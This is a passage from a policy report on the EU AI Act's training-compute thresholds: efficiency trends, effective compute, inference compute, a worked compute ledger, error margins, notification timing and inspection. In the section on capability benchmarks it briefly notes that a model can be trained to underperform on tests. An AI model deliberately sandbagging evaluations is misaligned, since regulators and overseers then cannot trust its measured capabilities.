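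The last estimate comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Its author, Anson Ho, calls the estimate a best guess that might change from day to day. Few developers publish their training compute, and benchmarks rarely stay useful long enough to show a trend. Ho's 2024 model also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

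Much of the improvement may come from data. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he offered little detailed evidence. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The experiment didn't cover reinforcement learning or synthetic data. Better filtering may help large models less, as Mohri and colleagues also found.

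These gains don't simply multiply. Using the newest data and the newest recipe together reduced compute by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains (12 × 3.7) gives 44. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for changes to a model's design and training. All the changes together gave a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7.

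Gundlach and colleagues also found that some efficiency gains grow with the amount of compute. Transformers, the design behind current language models, needed about 1/8 of the compute that LSTMs, an older design, needed to reach a fairly high loss, but only 1/29 to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023 training runs, they estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times over LSTMs. The switch to transformers and a better balance between parameters and data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. But their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude.

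Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that multi-query attention, which saves memory, hardly helped the small models of 2019 but later became important for large ones. Developers with less compute may therefore benefit less from algorithmic progress than its yearly averages suggest.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

If efficiency improves sixfold every year, a developer can match a two-year-old model that took 10^25 FLOP with about 2.8 × 10^23. If it improves tenfold, 10^23 FLOP, the EU's lower threshold, would be enough. If it doubles, the developer would still need 2.5 × 10^24. A regulator who wanted to catch every model above a fixed level of capability would have to lower the threshold, but current estimates are too uncertain to determine by how much.

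Meanwhile, the largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A regulator who wanted to cover only the leading models would therefore have to raise the threshold.

Erben and colleagues choose the second aim. They want the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that the regulator has enough staff to examine each one properly. They recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. Under the higher threshold, Llama 3.1 405B, at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

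Erben and colleagues consider setting the threshold automatically at a tenth of the largest known training run. This would keep pace with the industry, but developers couldn't plan around it, and leading companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose. They lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body and suggest reviews twice a year.

Their approach would fail if developers kept reusing existing base models and improved them mainly through post-training that takes little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, but GPT-5 is at least a partial example, since OpenAI got a better model from less training compute. GPT-5 may have been an exception, because Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again.

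### Weighting operations by their effect

A regulator could adjust each model's total for the quality of its training methods instead of changing the threshold. The adjusted total, called effective compute, is the number of operations multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a reference recipe. If a model was trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and its developer's methods are three times as efficient as the reference, its effective compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold.

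Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. The efficiency multiplier depends on the training recipe chosen as the reference, and Gundlach and colleagues show that progress can look exponential relative to one reference and nonexistent relative to another. If efficiency gains depend on scale, the regulator would also need results from training runs close in size to the model in question. Erben and colleagues consider such runs prohibitively expensive at the scale of leading models.

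Assigning each method its own multiplier doesn't solve the problem, because the gain from using methods together can differ from the product of their separate gains. Suppose the figures from the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues applied to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Multiplying the separate gains would give an effective compute of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but using the measured combined gain would give 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below it.

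Distillation also makes training compute a less reliable predictor of capability. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. This roughly 30-fold reduction doesn't carry over to larger runs. If the best available teacher took 10^25 FLOP to train, a student can approach its abilities with much less compute, but a student trained with 10^25 FLOP won't perform like a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

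Effective compute is useful for studying trends and deciding when to revise a threshold, but it is a poor basis for classifying individual models because estimates of efficiency progress in a single year differ by a factor of 50. The counting schemes compared earlier gave totals that differed by about a factor of two for the same project.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler would use compute only to select models for capability tests, though they would let precautionary duties start at the threshold if the regulator can lift them when tests show they are unnecessary. Counting errors then matter less for a harmless model above the threshold, which is just tested unnecessarily. But a dangerous model below the threshold may never be tested. That is a reason to set the threshold fairly low, which conflicts with the argument for raising it to 10^26 to save the regulator's time.

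Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because the research linking compute to loss covers pre-training and partly because fine-tuning took little compute. The second reason no longer applies to models with a large reinforcement learning stage. For a model like GPT-5, counting only pre-training would leave out the stage that OpenAI expanded.

In a separate study for the Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a method for testing models' capabilities. They combine scores from benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), GPQA Diamond (science), MATH (competition maths) and HumanEval (programming) into a weighted total. The weights come from principal components analysis, a statistical technique for finding the combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. The enforcement authority would choose a reference model whose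 score would set the threshold for high-impact capabilities.

This method could identify a well-distilled student or a model with unusually good data, whatever its compute. But it works only once the model exists, so it can't give advance notice the way a planned compute total does. Erben and colleagues add that results depend on how testers phrase the questions and that a developer can train a model to underperform. Benchmarks also quickly become too easy to show differences between the best models. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore recommend updating the method every six months, and they include safeguards against deliberate underperformance.

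Erben and colleagues also consider a threshold based on training cost, but see little advantage in it. The price of computation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so a fixed sum would buy about 4.5 times as many operations after five years. Regulators would also have to decide whether training cost includes salaries and experiments.

### Hooker's objections

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds oversimplify the problem and may do little to reduce risk. Erben and colleagues answer each of her main points.

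One critic of compute thresholds objects that small models often outperform larger ones. Others reply that the European Commission can also classify models below the threshold as systemic-risk models. This is a safeguard, but the Commission first has to learn of the model, and a provider below the threshold has no duty to tell the Commission about it.

Hooker also finds no clear scientific justification for a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26. Erben and colleagues agree that regulators should explain their choice, and suggest that the goal could be to cover a set number of leading models. That makes the threshold less arbitrary, but the number would depend more on the regulator's capacity than on how dangerous the models are.

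Defenders of compute thresholds answer the objection that compute doesn't measure data quality or better training techniques by saying that regulators can adjust the threshold as these improve. But an adjustment applies to every developer equally, so it can't separate a company with excellent data from one with poor data and the same compute, whereas capability tests can.

Her warning that fixed thresholds soon become outdated gets a similar answer, continuous revision. It works only if regulators actually revise the number.

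Heim and Koessler think Hooker raises relevant challenges but pays too little attention to how the laws use thresholds. Her criticism is strongest against a law that treats the compute total as the final assessment of a model's risk.

### Compute spent answering users

A model's training total doesn't include inference compute, the operations it uses to answer people after release. Recital 111 of the AI Act covers only activities before deployment. Erben and colleagues also leave out inference compute, because the companies and people who use a model decide how much compute to use for each answer. Including it would also make the total keep growing after release, so a model could cross the threshold just because many people use it.

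Answering requests can take a very large amount of compute. If a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning, one answer takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP. Generating 100 answers and choosing the best takes 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so 50 million such requests would take 10^25 FLOP, none of which counts towards the training total.

One training total can correspond to several levels of capability, depending on how much compute the model uses to answer. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, picking the best of 100 answers gave the same improvement in maths results as 26 times more training, and required almost no training itself. A developer could therefore stay below a threshold by training a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. The smaller model would cost more to run, which limits this strategy for mass-market products but much less for a few valuable or dangerous tasks.

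Regulators could reduce this gap by testing models with as much inference compute as a determined user could afford. The results would still go out of date as chips and software improve. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

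## Estimating, documenting and checking the total

A provider whose model is near a threshold has to estimate the model's training compute, and the regulator needs some way to check that estimate. The hypothetical model below is above the European systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP on some readings of the rules and below it on others.

### One model, four totals

A company pre-trains a language model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. One trillion of these are private synthetic data, which the company selected from 5 trillion tokens that an older 200-billion-parameter model generated. In reinforcement learning, the new model generates 3 trillion tokens of rollouts, a program scores the answers, and the model trains on 1 trillion of the tokens. The company also attaches an image encoder that took 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Before pre-training, it ran a 5-billion-parameter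 scoring model over 20 trillion tokens of web text.

| Activity | Calculation | Amount (10^24 FLOP) | Running total (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 × (1.2 × 10^13) | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Training passes in reinforcement learning | 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| Earlier training of the image encoder | Its developer's figure | 0.05 | 7.85 |
| Generating rollouts | 2 × 10^11 × (3 × 10^12) | 0.6 | 8.45 |
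| Generating synthetic data, including discarded text | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) | 2.0 | 10.45 |
| Scoring the web text | 2 × (5 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^13) | 0.2 | 10.65 |

The lowest complete total, 7.85 × 10^24 FLOP, covers only operations that updated parameters now in the model. It is based on a narrow reading of the count that the European Commission uses for models without systemic risk. Without the encoder's earlier training, which the guidelines don't clearly assign to this count, the total would be 7.8 × 10^24. Both figures are far above 10^23, so the model meets the compute part of the general-purpose criterion. The systemic-risk threshold, however, applies to the cumulative amount of compute.

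Adding the rollouts gives 8.45 × 10^24. This is the total under Erben and colleagues' proposed default rule, which leaves out reusable data. The provider could also arrive at this total under the Commission's guidelines by publishing the whole synthetic dataset and leaving the scoring out of the count.

With the dataset private, the Commission's rule on synthetic data raises the total to 10.45 × 10^24. Including scoring brings it to 10.65 × 10^24 if the general rule on compute that contributed to capabilities covers data curation, which is the more natural reading. Both totals exceed the threshold, so the dispute over scoring makes no difference for this model.

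Casper and colleagues would probably also count the compute used to train the older model, unless that model was openly available before the project began. If the older model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, counting its training adds 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and more than doubles the total.

### The 30% margin

The European Commission allows a 30% margin of error, measured against the figure the provider reports, because precise figures can be hard to obtain, particularly before training ends. For example, a provider that assumes 40% utilisation when its chips achieved 50% underestimates compute by 25% of the reported figure.

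A reported total of 8.45 × 10^24 therefore allows for a true value between 5.9 × 10^24 and 1.10 × 10^25. That range includes the broadest total in the ledger, 10.65 × 10^24, so a provider could leave out all the synthetic data and scoring and still report a figure within 30% of the full count. Only a provider that reports the narrowest total, 7.85 × 10^24, would need a larger margin, because the two totals above the threshold are 33% and 36% higher.

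The margin can be this large relative to a classification choice because pre-training makes up most of the total. If a provider omits a share x of the true total, the error relative to its reported figure is

x ÷ (1 − x),

which stays below 30% as long as x is below about 23%. In the ledger, synthetic data makes up 19% of the broadest total, rollouts 6% and scoring 2%. Models with much more reinforcement learning or synthetic data could have disputed items too large for the margin to cover.

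The margin doesn't cover deliberate omissions, but a regulator who sees only "8.5 × 10^24" can't tell whether the provider misjudged its chips' utilisation or used a narrower definition. Providers could make this clear by stating which activities they counted and the uncertainty for each.

If a reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side of the threshold. All four totals in the ledger are in that range. The Commission bases the notification requirement on the estimate, not the top of its range, so a provider with an honest estimate of 9.9 × 10^24 doesn't have to notify yet but has to keep monitoring its compute.

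Rounding causes a smaller problem. The notification must give the total to two significant figures, so 1.045 × 10^25 becomes 1.0 × 10^25, which equals the threshold. The AI Act's presumption applies only above 10^25, so the provider should compare the unrounded figure with the threshold.

### Two estimates of the same work

The European Commission accepts an estimate based on either hardware use or the model's design. Rule R2 in the study by Erben and colleagues would require providers to report both estimates, and the regulator would compare their geometric mean with the threshold. The study's average gap of 1.4 between the two methods comes from 23 estimates and has a standard deviation of 0.68, so some pairs were much further apart.

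Suppose the provider calculates 8.45 × 10^24 from parameters and tokens, and its hardware estimate is 1.4 times as high. The geometric mean is

√[(8.45 × 10^24) × (1.183 × 10^25)] ≈ 9.998 × 10^24 FLOP,

just below the threshold. An annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which gives 9.86 × 10^24. This is probably a slip, since the main text argues for the geometric mean on the grounds that it handles ratios properly. The difference is only 1.4% here, but it grows as the estimates move apart.

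Averaging makes sense only if both estimates cover the same work. If the company used one cluster for everything except the encoder's training, a perfect hardware estimate would come to 10.6 × 10^24. The geometric mean of that and the parameter-based estimate, 8.45 × 10^24, is about 9.5 × 10^24, which doesn't correspond to any definition. Erben and colleagues also suggest using the hardware estimate as a ceiling, which would work better in this case. The provider would then have to explain the difference of 2.15 × 10^24, which would come from synthetic data and scoring.

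The two estimates also need to be independent. Developers often calculate utilisation from the speed at which the model processes tokens:

U = 6P × (tokens per second) ÷ (N × H).

Putting this U into the hardware formula, N × L × H × U, cancels the number of chips and their peak speed, leaving 6P × (tokens per second) × L, or 6PD. The two methods then agree exactly even if the provider has misreported the number of tokens. To catch such an error, an inspector would need utilisation measured on the chips, or figures from comparable runs.

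Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator could make a third estimate itself, from electricity use. At 40% utilisation, the pre-training in the ledger takes about 5.1 million hours on H100 chips. If each chip draws one kilowatt, including its share of cooling and networking, that comes to about 5.1 gigawatt-hours. If the electricity bill showed 9 gigawatt-hours, the regulator would have reason to ask what the rest was used for. The difference wouldn't prove that the provider had under-reported, because the cluster may have done other work.

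### Records for each activity

Providers of general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk, must keep technical documentation that includes training compute, training time and energy consumption, unless the exemption for open models covers them. The European Commission also expects providers to document how they estimated compute, what they assumed and how uncertain the estimate is. The annex on compute doesn't prescribe a format for these records.

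Much of the necessary information is missing from the finished model and its dataset, so the provider has to record it during development.

| Activity | Figures needed | What the finished model and dataset don't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Active parameters, tokens, sequence lengths, chip-hours | Chip-hours and utilisation |
| Reinforcement learning | Tokens read, generated and trained on; size of any reward model | Rollouts that led to no update |
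| Synthetic data | Generator's active parameters, all tokens it read and wrote | Rejected samples and prompts |
| Reused encoder | Its developer's compute figure, or its size and training data | Extra passes during its training |
| Data scoring | Scorer's size, tokens before filtering | Rejected pages |

Erben and colleagues also want providers to prepare a diagram of how data moves between training phases and a formula for each phase, citing the documents its inputs come from. Casper and colleagues compare their itemised reports to the accounts companies file with financial regulators.

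Complete chip logs would be too much for a regulator to process. Erben and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure about every 30 minutes, and they suggest that regulators instead accept averages for utilisation and the number of working chips, along with the total running time. Failures have little effect on the compute total. During Llama 3's training, they occurred roughly every three hours and lowered utilisation by an estimated 1%.

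Compute is harder to estimate when a chip runs several jobs at once. If a chip trains one model with 16-bit numbers while generating text from another model with 8-bit numbers, standard tools can't measure each job's utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend using the chip's peak speed for the smaller format. That speed is typically twice the 16-bit peak, so the estimate for the 16-bit work could be double the true amount. A provider could avoid this by running counted and uncounted work on separate machines, but moving data between them would slow some training methods.

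Erben and colleagues prefer hardware estimates for regulation because they are simple and reveal less about the model's design. But a European provider can't get the legal total from chip-hours alone, because the Commission excludes some techniques. The provider also needs a log of each job's purpose. This is easy to keep if engineers label jobs when they start them, but hard to reconstruct a year later.

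### When the provider must know

The two-week period for notifying the European Commission can start before training does. Because companies reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins.

By that point, the company in the ledger has generated its synthetic data and scored its web text. Together with the encoder, these steps account for 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP. Pre-training will bring the total to 9.45 × 10^24, and the planned reinforcement learning will bring it to 10.65 × 10^24. On this reading, the company has to notify before it starts training the model.

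If the company hasn't yet planned any reinforcement learning, its estimate is 9.45 × 10^24 and it doesn't have to notify. If it approves the reinforcement learning six months later, the total will cross 10^25 a little under halfway through that stage. But the two-week notification period starts when the company learns that the total will cross the threshold, which is probably when it approves the budget. The person who approves the budget therefore needs to know the running total, including compute from work that other teams finished before pre-training.

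Erben and colleagues compare several possible moments for notification:

| Stage | Time before training | What the provider knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months | Approximate size, maximum available compute |
| Design of the model | 1 to 3 months | Rough parameter count and amount of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks | Tested design and settings |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks | Final configuration and reserved chips |

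They favour the last of these, because the provider then has a reliable estimate but hasn't yet used most of the compute. Their summary instead puts the first notification three to four weeks before training, and adds reports after training and once the model is final. They also warn that there may be no single moment for notification if a company keeps updating one model indefinitely. In that case, they would tie notification to the decision to adopt a training plan that will exceed the threshold within a set period.

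In a borderline case, the provider can notify the Commission and argue at the same time that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, using actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission will consider how far the total exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.05 × 10^25 should have a better chance than one at 5 × 10^25. The provider has to prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If it doesn't notify, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the company. For a provider with a ledger like this one, notifying and contesting the classification seems safer than relying on a narrow count.

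### What an inspector could confirm

Pre-training is the easiest part to check. An inspector can compare the parameter count, the number of tokens, the chip-hours and the electricity use, and a provider would have to falsify all of them consistently to mislead the inspector. Erben and colleagues concede that such comparisons can't reliably detect fraud, because the provider supplies most of the figures. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten between two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. That test would catch gross misreporting, but it is too coarse for even the largest dispute in the ledger, which changes the total by only about a quarter.

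If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider's billing records offer a separate check. Tens of thousands of closely connected chips running for weeks suggest a large training run. Synthetic data generation is harder to spot in these records because a developer can run it on small groups of machines in different places, much like ordinary work for customers. If a company splits its work between several cloud providers, each provider's records cover only part of it, and if the company owns the data centre, there are no such records. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act gives the regulator access to cloud records. Erben and colleagues suggest that AI companies could voluntarily request these records as proof of compliance.

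What an inspector can confirm about data from elsewhere depends on how the company obtained it:

- **An older model of its own.** The generator's size and its job logs are enough to calculate the full 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company kept no logs, the inspector can still count the trillion tokens in the training set, which took at least 4 × 10^23 FLOP to generate. With that minimum, the ledger's broadest total falls to 9.05 × 10^24, below the threshold. The classification depends on 4 trillion tokens that the company may have deleted.
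- **A closed model, through an online service.** Invoices can confirm the 5 trillion tokens, but the company doesn't know the generator's size. With anything from 50 to 400 billion active parameters, generation takes between 5 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total is between 9.15 × 10^24 and 1.265 × 10^25.
- **A finished dataset from a vendor.** The buyer may know neither the model nor the number of rejected samples. Erben and colleagues add that it is difficult to tell from a dataset whether it contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it.

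For purchases, Casper and colleagues suggest estimating compute from its market price. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the text from the online service costs $5 million. At the price Erben and colleagues cite, about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, that would correspond to 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. This is more than three times the ledger's figure because a service's price also covers profit and idle chips. An invoice is therefore good evidence of how much data a company bought, but a poor measure of the compute used to produce it. Using the price-based estimate would raise the total to 1.58 × 10^25 FLOP, and the true value would lie outside the 30% margin.

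None of this helps if a company never declares a run. Erben and colleagues discuss requiring cloud providers to identify their largest customers, as banks do, and keeping a register of large clusters. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10^20 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days. A register with the same limit would therefore miss smaller clusters that could reach 10^25 FLOP in a few weeks.

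The regulator could also look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Good data or distillation can produce the same result in an honestly reported model, so unusual performance is only a reason to ask for records. Employees may be a better source, since they know which jobs ran and what the company deleted. Eventually, chips could log their own computations for inspectors, but Erben and colleagues said in 2025 that the technology wasn't available yet.

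### Commission practice in 2026

Providers now submit systemic-risk notifications and any later requests for reassessment through the online platform EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The AI Office has also opened tools for whistleblowers and complaints, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports its enforcement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

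Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* doesn't list training compute among the subjects of the AI Office's first formal requests for information. It describes one set about safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. A second set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, five days later than Mätzler does.

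The Commission can fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to such requests. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model. An evaluation can show what the model can do, but not how many samples the developer generated and discarded.
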